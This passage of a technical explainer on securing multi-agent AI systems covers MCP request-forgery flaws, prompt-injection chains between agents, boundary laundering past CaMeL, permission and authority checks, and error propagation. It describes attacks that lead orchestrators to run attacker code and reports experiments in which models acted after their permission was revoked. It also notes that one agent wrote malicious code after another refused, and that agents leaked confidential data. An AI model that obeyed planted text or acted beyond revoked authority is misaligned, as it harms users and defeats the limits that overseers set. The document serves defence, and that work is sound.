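| Rapid7 | A caller could insert data into a database-style query | Fixed |
| Five US federal servers | Various findings, including on a server for veterans' claims | Open |

Google's flaw is the best documented publicly. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that an attacker or a malicious prompt could supply a crafted path that led to a redirect, which the toolbox would then follow to an internal or external address. The company rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and recorded no known exploitation. Google's fix checks addresses against permitted and blocked ranges and guards against DNS rebinding. For JPMorgan, Weaviate and the two governments, the details come mainly from Mohiuddin. Rapid7's flaw scored only 2.7 and wasn't request forgery.

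Mohiuddin's wider claim is about what he calls protocol pivoting. He set it out in June in an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (the draft gives his surname as Syed), describes four steps:

1. An agent reads a planted instruction.
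2. The instruction leads the agent to use an MCP tool on an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which treats it as a trusted request.
4. The second agent deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

Press accounts have merged this claim with the confirmed flaws in the table, which don't need a second agent. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, for example, states that in every case an attacker could get one agent to pass malicious instructions to others. But Google's toolbox would have sent the forged request whether the path came from one agent, a chain of ten or an ordinary program. The June draft itself says that its scanner had detected such flaws only in test servers, and it leaves the crossing between protocols for further analysis.

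*ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) reports that Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, considers protocol pivoting essentially a form of prompt injection, not a new type of attack. He is right about how the attack starts, since it needs an agent to follow planted text. Mohiuddin's term describes the next step, in which the receiving agent trusts a request because it came from another agent. The shop's refund agent has this problem even without a change of protocol, because it trusts the intake agent's messages.

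Mohiuddin had argued in May that the request-forgery problem was structural, and predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would all introduce it. The five fixes support this to some extent. JPMorgan's case is especially strong evidence because its server was a modified copy of an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so the flaw was not inherited. But he doesn't report how many servers he tested, and developers made the same mistake in web software long before MCP. The findings show that MCP developers often forget to check addresses, but they are weak evidence about how often agents mislead each other.

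There is better evidence that connected components can be unsafe even when each looks safe alone. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reports that the security company Cyata ran code remotely by combining flaws in Anthropic's Git server with Anthropic's file server. This attack crossed from one MCP server to another but involved no second agent.

The draft's claim that MCP has no binding security requirements is also wrong. The issuer check is one such requirement, and protection against request forgery is another. Rapid7 lists an entry for Spring AI, a Java toolkit, whose MCP security component left out the request forgery protections that the MCP rules made mandatory. The draft's advice that servers refuse tool calls until the opening handshake is complete is also out of date, because the July version removed the handshake.

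Its advice on request forgery is sound. A server should check the network address at the moment it connects, since a domain name can resolve to a different address after an earlier check. It shouldn't follow redirects by default, and the operating system should block outgoing connections that the server doesn't need. If the payments server only needs to reach one bank, the shop can allow connections only to that bank's address.

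### SMCP, hardware attestation and the Agent Name Service

Several proposals would strengthen identity checks on these connections. One research design, Secure Model Context Protocol (SMCP), would give clients and servers verified identities, require each to authenticate the other, and attach security information to every call for policy checks and logs. This would make impostor servers harder to run and incidents easier to trace. It wouldn't have prevented the Google or Doris flaws, because an authenticated agent can still send a dangerous address or query after reading a planted instruction.

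Customers can't see what code a remote server runs, but hardware attestation gives them a way to check. As the program loads, a special processor computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The customer's client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version someone has reviewed. If the operator secretly replaces the program, the hashes no longer match.

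Attestation would be valuable for the 67% of servers that run on their publishers' machines, but only if the publisher releases the code and others can build exactly the same program from it. Attestation also can't show that the program has no bugs. A server could pass the check and then load hostile tool descriptions from a database that the hash doesn't cover. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines extracted attestation keys from Intel processors, so a customer still has to trust whoever houses the server.

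The Agent Name Service is a proposed directory modelled on the internet's domain name system. An agent's operator would register a name with a certificate, and other agents could look up that name to get the agent's verified address and a list of its abilities. The shop doesn't really need this for its courier, because it can get the right domain and key when it signs the contract. A directory would be more useful for agents the shop has never dealt with, such as one writing on a customer's behalf. It could confirm who registered that agent, but fraudsters can register names too, so this wouldn't show that the agent is trustworthy.

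## Limiting what one agent can do on another's behalf

A login and a verified Agent Card show which agent is making a request, but not whether that agent is entitled to what it asks for.

### The confused deputy

The shop's refund agent can become a confused deputy because it acts on the intake agent's requests without verifying them. The intake agent can't pay anyone, but it can put a refund request in the queue. The refund agent then requests the payment with its own credentials, so the payments server receives a valid request from an agent that may issue refunds.

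Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. A user with no access to those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the file. Every access check worked as designed. The compiler was acting partly on its own authority and partly on the user's, and the system had no way to determine which applied to a given write.

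Agents are especially prone to this, because any text in an agent's context window can influence how it uses its permissions.

### Hostile content that redirects a whole system

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In each test, a user asked the system to open a file or web page that contained hostile text. The agent that read it reported to an orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others. The hostile text imitated a status report, such as an error message, which led the orchestrator to pass the content to an agent that could run code.

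A hostile web page got the systems to run the attacker's code 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models. Some combinations of model and orchestrator ran it every time. Older prompt injections, which target a single agent, almost never got the same systems to run the attacker's code. The difference probably arises because an orchestrator has to act on other agents' error reports to do its job.

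Refusals by individual agents didn't reliably stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, a coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it.

These models date from early 2025, so the rates may well be lower now. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* reproduces the attack in Google's Agent Development Kit and adds several variations. In one, a hostile page poisons the web agent's memory, and a later, unrelated page triggers the attack. Another exploits a loop in which the code agent publishes pages that the web agent then reads. A third gets past a model that screens web content, because the hostile text arrives inside a link from the user. Trail of Bits reports no success rates, so the demonstrations show only that such attacks are possible.

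Trail of Bits recommends that ordinary software, rather than an agent, check the chain of requests before anything runs, because an attacker can get an agent to report that a security check has passed.

### Permissions that shrink at every hand-off

One remedy is to give an agent only the permissions it needs for the current task, and never to let them grow when the task changes hands. If agent *a* hands task *t* to agent *b*, the rule is:

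*P*(*b*, *t*) ⊆ *P*(*a*, *t*) ∩ *P*(*b*)

*P*(*a*, *t*) is what the sender may do for this task, and *P*(*b*) is the most the receiver may ever do.

Under this rule, the shop's current design wouldn't work at all. The intake agent has no permission to pay, so it can't pass one on, and the refund agent couldn't pay on its request. The permission has to come from the manager instead. The intake agent's message can start the process, but ordinary software should issue the grant after looking up the order:

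| Holder | Permission |
|---|---|
| Manager | Any refund |
| Refund agent, in general | Refunds of up to $100 within the time limit |
| Refund agent, for order 5514 | One refund of up to $80 to the original card, until 4 pm today |
| Courier's agent | Answer a question about one parcel |

A planted instruction to refund a different order would now fail, because the grant covers only order 5514.

*Mandato* (2026) describes a program outside the agents that enforces such limits by checking each tool call against a chain of digitally signed mandates, without using a model. It permits the call if a mandate covers it, asks a person if the mandate requires confirmation, and otherwise refuses. It also refuses if a mandate has expired, a signature is invalid, the tool is unknown, or the list of revoked mandates is too old. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes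 a similar system, Progent, which can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them.

Permissions also shouldn't pass to a replacement agent by default. In one test case in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), someone revokes an agent's grant and brings in a successor. The successor must get new authority before it acts, but the original commitment must stay on record. If the shop replaced its refund agent halfway through a claim, it would still owe the customer an answer, but the new agent would need its own grant to pay.

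Narrow permissions limit the damage from a dishonest request, but they don't ensure that requests are honest. A customer who falsely reports a cracked $80 lamp is asking for something those permissions allow.

### Checking authority when the action commits

The manager might withdraw the grant while the refund agent waits for the courier's report, so the grant, like the data, can change between check and use.

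In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues that the service carrying out an action should check authority at the moment the action takes effect. He collected 17 published advisories about flaws in three agent products, all since fixed. In 12, the product did something that the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the user couldn't see. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting the approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, OpenClaw, so the collection is weak evidence of how common these flaws are in other products.

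His proposed rule, commit-time authorization, requires one complete justification for the exact action. For the $80 refund, it would have these parts:

- *Grant.* The manager's permission is still in force.
- *Premises.* The facts behind the permission, such as the claim's version and the time limit, haven't changed.
- *Dependencies.* The courier's report has arrived.
- *Binding.* The order, amount and payee match the grant.
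- *Eligibility.* Nobody has cancelled or replaced this run of the agent.

The parts must all belong to the same justification. Suppose the manager approves version 1 of a claim, and the customer then changes the claim to version 2. The manager approves version 2 but later withdraws that approval. A program that checks each part separately would find an approval still in force (for version 1) and an approval for the current version (since withdrawn), and would pay the claim even though nobody currently approves version 2.

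Santos-Grueiro tested how five models behave when authority changes in the middle of a task. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised action on a service that didn't check:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
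| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. The "no signal" column is partly unfair to the models, because in some runs they had no way to discover the change. But even when their ordinary tools would have revealed the change, they usually went ahead. A status tool helped GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but helped the other models much less. Notices worked well for the three strongest models, but a notice can't help if the manager withdraws the approval after the agent's last step.

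An agent can score well on ordinary measures of success while acting without permission. In a coding test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs and then tried to publish the code after someone had revoked their permission to do so. A service that checked only whether the code repository had changed accepted all 12 attempts, and all the code passed its tests. A service that also checked the permission accepted none. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent then published to a staging site for which it had separate permission, as its instructions allowed.

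In the shop, the manager's approvals and the payments are on different servers, so one database operation can't check both. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact action. The payments server uses up the reservation as it pays. A complete write took about 50 milliseconds in his tests. A reservation can outlive the approval it is based on, so the shop should let it expire within seconds. The check protects only actions that pass through it, and only against changes in facts the developers listed.

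### Labels that follow data

Commit-time checks establish whether the refund agent may pay, but they don't show whether a stranger's text influenced the decision. Information-flow control tracks this by attaching a label to every piece of data. The label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When software or a model combines *x* and *y*, the result gets the stricter label. Only people who may read both can read it, as with summaries in shared memory, and it is trusted only if both are:

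trusted(*x*, *y*) = trusted(*x*) and trusted(*y*)

One untrusted source therefore makes the whole result untrusted. Like a provenance record, the label has to stay with the data in messages and shared memory.

Applied naively, the rule would stop most useful work, because everything an agent produced after reading a customer's email would be untrusted. CaMeL and Fides avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that selects the agent's actions.

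Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how CaMeL works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores tool results in variables that the planning model never sees.
3. If the program needs to summarise a text or extract something from it, it uses a separate model that has no access to tools.
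4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks it against the security policy before every tool call.

A hostile email can affect the values in the program and which of its existing branches runs, but it can't add a step.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a more flexible system developed at Microsoft. Its planning model still chooses each step after seeing what happened in the last one. Fides hides a tool result in a variable only if showing it would change the label of the model's context. If the planner needs to know something about the hidden text, a separate model without tools answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for a planted instruction. A policy engine checks the labels before any action with consequences.

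### One refund with labels

For the cracked lamp, the shop might label its data like this:

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | No | Customer and shop |
| Intake agent's note about the email | No | Customer and shop |
| Price, card and delivery date from the order database | Yes | Customer and shop |
| The 14-day rule | Yes | Anyone |
| Courier's damage report | Yes | Courier and shop |
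| Summary of the note and the damage report | No | Shop |

The refund program takes the order number from the note, and ordinary software confirms that the order belongs to the customer. The program then looks up the order, compares the delivery date with the 14-day rule and checks with the courier about the parcel. If everything matches, it refunds the price listed in the order database to the card listed there.

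The shop's policy requires the amount and payee of a refund to be trusted. Both come from the order database, so the payment goes through. If the program had used a $100 figure requested in the email, the amount would have been untrusted and the interpreter would have blocked the payment.

The labels also limit what the shop can tell the customer. Only the shop may read the summary, because the customer may not read the courier's report and the courier may not read the email. The intake agent therefore can't paste the summary into its reply. To tell the customer that the courier confirmed the damage, for example, the shop would need a rule that releases that one fact.

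Labels don't ensure that the complaint is true. If the courier recorded a crushed box but the lamp inside was fine, a dishonest customer could still get the program to run its payment branch.

### Guarantees and lost tasks

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, with hostile text hidden in tool results. Fides stopped every attack in the benchmark when it had suitable policies, but some attacks succeeded when its policy checks were off, so its labels protect an agent only when a policy uses them.

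The effect of these defences on task completion depends on the model and the comparison. Costa and colleagues report that, with policy checks on, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. With the checks off, hiding and revealing data cut completed tasks by 6.3%. Wang and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. The CaMeL figures give a better idea of how much task completion a team loses by adding such a defence to an unprotected agent.

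The guarantees hold only if the software tracks every dependency. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that Python's flexible types and error handling make this hard to ensure, and recommends a small, purpose-built language. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a known gap in CaMeL's interpreter. For example, a program might change a value only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the program skips that line and the value can stay labelled as trusted, even though the email's content determined it.

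### When one protected agent calls another

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. When one agent calls another as a tool, the caller takes the user's role, so the second agent trusts everything in the caller's request.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. An orchestrator had to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A database agent fetched the applicants' details, and a notification agent could send Slack messages and emails. The researchers hid an instruction in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside address.

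The database agent and the orchestrator wrote the same programs as without the attack, because neither planning model received the hidden text. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the hidden instruction as part of a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

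They also prove that this weakness is general. It affects any system of this kind with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, if the agents can follow reasonably flexible instructions. There are two cases:

- If the agent with the tool can call another agent, some request will lead it to put the tool's result into its instructions to that agent.
- If another agent calls it, some request will lead the caller to take the result and put it into a second call to the same agent.

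In either case, untrusted data determines an agent's plan. The proof shows that some request is unsafe, not that every request is.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each call into a message, which contains instructions for the next agent's planning model, and a separate set of variables, which carry data that the model can't see. The interpreter blocks the call if the message depends on any tool result, and keeps the labels attached to the variables.

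The researchers adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks with each model and setup:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

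Every attack that got past CaMeL in individual agents used boundary laundering. The 0.2% average probably understates this weakness, because the attacks came from a single-agent benchmark. An attacker who knew how the agents passed work along could write text that one of them was likely to copy into a request. GPT-5.5's result without CaMeL also doesn't show that the model is immune, since attackers in a large public competition succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model.

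Most of the drop in task success comes from using CaMeL at all. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because an agent had to write its program before seeing the data. In some runs, for example, an agent couldn't find the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the caller's fixed program continued without detecting the substitution.

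The shop can use the same split. The refund queue would carry a fixed instruction to assess a damage claim, with the intake agent's note as data. But the guarantee covers only agents arranged as a tree, where each has one caller and they communicate only through calls and replies. It doesn't extend to the shop, because the shop's agents also use queues and shared memory. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave such systems to future work.

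### Failures between agents with private information

A shop can make all its own agents use the same labels, but it can't make the courier's agents use them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied what goes wrong when agents work for different people or organisations and can't see each other's files, tools or instructions.

The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios in eight areas, including legal work, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. Each agent ran in its own container and could reach the others only through a message hub. The agents used Claude Code, Codex or Cursor with recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Software and analysis agents tagged events in the logs. The researchers then grouped the tagged events into types of failure and checked the important ones against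 what each agent had actually done.

They arrived at 20 types of failure in four groups:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 5 | The lead agent never contacts the agent that has a needed document |
| Grounding and consistency | 5 | Two agents file different versions of the same agreement |
| Verification | 4 | An agent notices a contradiction and carries on |
| Conduct and fidelity | 6 | An agent reveals its client's confidential price limit |

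The researchers report which types of failure occur, but not how often each one does. They also report that no agent in the collection checked another agent's factual claim against a source unless the system required it.

Three of the types concern authority:

- *Scope distortion.* An agent drops, narrows or widens a limit when it passes on a task. The limits that changed included price ceilings, caps on renewals and requirements for approval.
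- *Lineage discontinuity.* Nobody can link the final action to the original grant and the delegations in between.
- *Temporal-validity failure.* An agent acts on an approval that has lapsed or hasn't yet taken effect.

Scope distortion can happen without an attacker. The manager might allow refunds of up to $100 for damaged goods, and the intake agent might leave out "for damaged goods" when passing this on, which would extend refunds to customers who simply changed their minds. The shop can prevent this by keeping limits in structured fields that software copies and agents can't rewrite.

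The same fields make an action traceable if each grant has an identifier and includes its parent's identifier. The payment record for `rf_20c9` would cite the grant for order 5514, which would cite the manager's general rule. If a link were missing, the payments server would refuse the payment. Without this chain, the shop might know that its refund agent paid $80 but not who authorised the payment.

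A task's outcome is a poor guide to these failures. In one dispute over a service contract, both sides filed matching credits of $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the result, even though the vendor's agent had revealed confidential findings.

### What a person should approve

The simplest safeguard against a confused deputy is to have the manager approve every refund. But if the shop makes 200 refunds a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, the manager would spend an hour and 40 minutes on requests that are nearly all fine, and would probably soon approve them without reading. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent prompts cause this confirmation fatigue and make the approver easier to deceive. Wang and colleagues list over-reliance as a remaining risk of human review, and cite experiments in which the interface's design changed how much people relied on an AI's suggestions.

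Even an attentive manager can approve the wrong action if the approval screen leaves out details, as in the advisories about hidden arguments. The software can also misapply a careful approval. In Santos-Grueiro's tests of the LangChain framework, all five models requested approval for two changes to the same record at the same time. The first change made the second approval out of date, but LangChain carried out both changes.

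Human approval therefore works best for rare decisions with serious consequences, with software handling the rest. A refund that stays within its grant, takes its amount and payee from the order database and has a matching damage report can go through automatically. The manager should see the cases where a rule can't decide:

- The customer wants the money sent to a different card.
- The courier's report contradicts the complaint.
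- One customer's refunds for the week exceed $200.
- Someone wants to change the refund limit or the 14-day rule.

For each case, the screen should show the exact amount and payee, the original email beside the intake agent's note, and the source of every fact. The manager's approval then becomes a new grant for that one payment, and the payments server checks it again before sending the money.

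## Stopping errors from spreading between agents

The shop's agents can act on a mistake that nobody planted, even when every permission is valid. Some of these mistakes come from incomplete messages or outdated facts, but an agent can also guess wrong and state the guess as fact.

### How a guess becomes an established fact

Suppose a customer writes that the lamp from order 8102 has a cracked shade, without saying how it happened.

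1. The intake agent assumes that the courier dropped the parcel. It writes "damaged in transit" in the refund request and in its note to the records agent.
2. The records agent saves the note in shared memory.
3. The refund agent finds the statement in both the request and the note, counts two sources, and saves a decision that calls the transit damage "confirmed".
4. A month later, a new run reviews the courier's record. It finds a confirmed case, with the refund agent as its author, and bills the courier $80.

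The customer may have cracked the shade while unpacking it. Each agent acted fairly reasonably on the text it had, but the last record no longer shows that the claim began as a guess. The AI Village agents made a similar mistake when they took an empty file as proof that an invented contact list existed.

### Why three agents can be worth one

Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change the shop's estimate. Suppose the odds of transit damage are 1 to 1. A check reports transit damage 90% of the time when it happened and 30% of the time when it didn't, so a positive report multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3.

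| Evidence | Calculation | Odds | Probability of transit damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One check, repeated by two more agents | 3 × 1 × 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Three independent checks that agree | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% |

When two agents repeat a third agent's report and would have done so whether it was right or wrong, their repetition adds no evidence. An agent that counts all three as separate evidence will treat a 75% chance as if it were 96%.

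Checks are independent if, whatever the truth is, an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. A depot scan and a customer's photograph of the box are nearly independent, unlike checks by three models that read the same email. Even models with separate sources may make the same mistakes, because they often share training data, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out.

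*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives a formula for a group whose errors are partly shared:

*P* = *ρp* + (1 − *ρ*)*P*ᵢₙ𝒹

Here *p* is one agent's error rate, *P*ᵢₙ𝒹 is the group's error rate if its members err independently, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and decide by majority vote, the group is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, 6.4% when *ρ* is 0.5, and 10% when the agents always err together.

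The paper's proof of this upper limit assumes that the agents either all share one error or all err independently, so the limit doesn't hold for majority votes in general. If errors mostly come in pairs, two wrong agents outvote the third, and the same correlation of 0.5 can produce a group error rate of 14.5%, which is higher than the rate for one agent.

### A model of how errors spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed single false claims through groups of agents. They use these definitions:

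- An *atomic falsehood* is a minimal statement that contradicts a reference, such as a verified tool result, or that lacks support in the evidence the agent had to rely on. "Damaged in transit" would count because the email doesn't support it.
- An agent *adopts* the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. Mentioning the claim in order to reject it doesn't count. The adoption probability *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the chance that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*.
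- The system reaches *false consensus* if the average adoption probability across all agents stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds.

The adoption probability changes from round to round like this:

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The product covers every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. *β* is the chance that each of them passes the claim on in a round, and *δ* is the rate at which agents drop it. If *β* is 0.5 and agent *i* reads one agent that has adopted the claim, agent *i* has a 50% chance of adopting it too. If it reads two such agents, the chance is 75%, even if the second only copied the first.

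From this model, the researchers derive a condition for early growth:

*β* *ρ*(*A*) > *δ*

*A* is the matrix of who reads whom. *ρ*(*A*), the size of its largest eigenvalue, measures how strongly the connections feed back on themselves (this *ρ* is not the correlation above). It is 4 for five agents that all read each other and 2 for a hub with four workers. For a one-way chain it is 0, so the condition predicts no growth, but average final coverage in the study's five-agent chain was 92%. The condition therefore misses errors that travel down a pipeline without feedback, as the shop's transit claim did.

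The model also describes how agents copy text better than how they come to believe a claim. Xie and colleagues first calibrated it with a random codeword that had no meaning for the task, and it fit logs of agents handling false claims much less closely. They describe the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

### Six frameworks

To test how far an error would spread, the researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions. They tested two frameworks that arrange agents in a chain (LangChain and MetaGPT), two with a central coordinator (CrewAI and LangGraph) and two in which all agents share a conversation (AutoGen and CAMEL). Although the teams included agents assigned to review the work, every agent adopted the error in five of the six frameworks, and an average of 89.2% did in LangChain.

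These figures probably overstate the spread of ordinary mistakes, since an agent has good reason to trust its instructions. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim as a message instead, it seldom reached the final result, although it did in 46.7% of MetaGPT's runs on mathematics tasks. Presenting the claim as company policy or a security warning raised the rate to between 77% and 100% in every framework except CrewAI, so an agent's mistaken guess is more likely to spread if it sounds official.

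How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In both frameworks with a coordinator, an error that started with the coordinator reached every agent. An error that started with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. In the shop, the records agent is most like the coordinator, because the other agents read what it saves.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. When they intervened at step 2, the error had affected an average of 1.0 rounds of work, compared with 3.9 at step 6. These figures show that wrong material accumulates, but they don't measure how strongly agents resist correction.

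### Tracking each claim

Their defence is a program that intercepts messages between agents and keeps a "lineage graph" of every claim, its source and the claims that support or contradict it. It works as follows:

1. A model splits each message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with those already confirmed. The program passes on claims that follow from the confirmed ones and blocks claims that contradict them.
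3. The other claims are uncertain. In Speed mode, the program forwards them with a warning. In Balanced mode, it verifies only those from influential agents, such as ones that summarise or decide. In Strict mode, it verifies them all against outside evidence.
4. If it blocks a claim, it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a set number of failed attempts, it drops the claim.

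The researchers tested this against planted claims in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. The averages were:

| Method | Runs without the error in the result | Runs with a usable, error-free result | Tokens per such result | Time per such result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Guard that checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 s |
| Control over which agent acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 s |
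| Lineage graph, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Lineage graph, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Lineage graph, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |

The third column matters because a system that stops working also spreads no errors. Balanced mode did almost as well as Strict while using about half the tokens. But some individual results were weaker than the averages. In LangGraph, Speed mode kept the error out of only 58.3% of runs when the claim was presented as company policy.

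Blocking was essential. With the checks on but the blocking removed, only 3.1% of runs avoided the error, about the same as with no defence (2.2%).

The comparison model is cautious but not very accurate. On a set of claims labelled by people, it approved only 2.3% of the unsupported ones, but it approved so few claims that a fifth of those it approved were unsupported. Verification also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built for these tasks. The shop has no such reference for how a shade cracked, so its transit claim would probably remain uncertain.

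### Do more agents add errors or remove them?

Two papers from June 2026 seem to give opposite answers. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, the hallucination score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with unsupported claims, fell from 0.422 to 0.272. The paper also traced claims from one agent to the next and classed 35.2% as corrected and 19.4% as weakened. The error survived unchanged in 21.3% of cases and got worse in 7.3%.

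Part of this improvement comes from the choice of models. Each model's average exactly matches the average for one position, which implies that in the main runs GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always third. In a separate test of different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it answered first. Later agents therefore seem to remove errors, but the effect is smaller than in the headline figures.

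They also removed some correct information. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains, and 11.4% of the traced claims disappeared. A single agent with access to retrieved documents had an accuracy of 0.815, but its hallucination score of 0.352 was higher than the chain's. For the shop, looking up the courier's data is probably more useful than asking a third agent to improve the note.

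In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents discussed 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Without interference, errors didn't grow. The final hallucination rate was 0.94 times the first-round rate in one table and equal to it in another. Errors grew by 12% to 45% when agents planted false claims or someone corrupted the program that verified claims. Because errors grew only under attack, the two papers agree more than their titles suggest.

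Both papers measure hallucination rates in running systems and add theory about how errors spread. *Hallucination Cascade* gives an equation for how errors carry over between agents, but leaves learning its parameters from data to future work. *Collective Hallucination* calculates the probability that one agent adopts another's claim from an assumed formula based on the sender's confidence, the disagreement between the agents and their positions in the network. Jamshidi adds up these probabilities to get a "reproduction number", where a value above 1 is meant to show that a false claim spreads faster than it dies out. This number is calculated from the assumed formula, not from counts of agents that adopted a claim.

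Measurements of how errors spread can also be wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) found that an automatic judge penalised agents for reporting another agent's mistake. Such a judge would make a team that corrects its errors appear to be spreading them.

### When agents correct errors and when they entrench them

A later agent is most useful when it has something the earlier ones lacked, such as a better model or new evidence. The tests of different orders suggest that a better model helps, and in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a second table of data helped many runs recover from a lost observation.

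New evidence doesn't always stop an error from spreading, because an agent may defer to another agent. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined single handoffs in which the receiver had enough evidence to correct the sender. Some receivers cited the correct evidence in their reasoning and still adopted the sender's wrong answer. It might help to have the checking agent reach its own answer before it sees the one it is checking.

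More agents and longer discussions lead to more errors if false claims keep circulating. In Jamshidi's tests under attack, the hallucination rate rose from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve. With six agents, it rose from 8.2% after one round to 16.1% after ten. Errors also depended on how the agents were connected, growing by 18% when each agent communicated only with its neighbours in a ring and by 45% in a network with a few highly connected agents.

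A team can look for weak points in its system by giving each agent a wrong input and recording how it responds. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, used such responses to predict how errors would spread through six workflows. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. The test should also include correct inputs, because the receiving agent may replace a correct answer with a wrong one (*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

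### Controls on unchecked claims

The shop could store the transit claim like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Claim | The courier damaged the lamp |
| Type | Inference by the intake agent |
| Original evidence | Customer's email, which mentions only a cracked shade |
| Independent checks | None |
| Permitted use | Ask the courier about the parcel |

If every copy of the claim keeps its link to the original email, the refund agent's software can detect that the request and the note have the same source and count them as one piece of evidence. Someone or something still has to check the claim against the email, because a link doesn't ensure that the source supports the claim.

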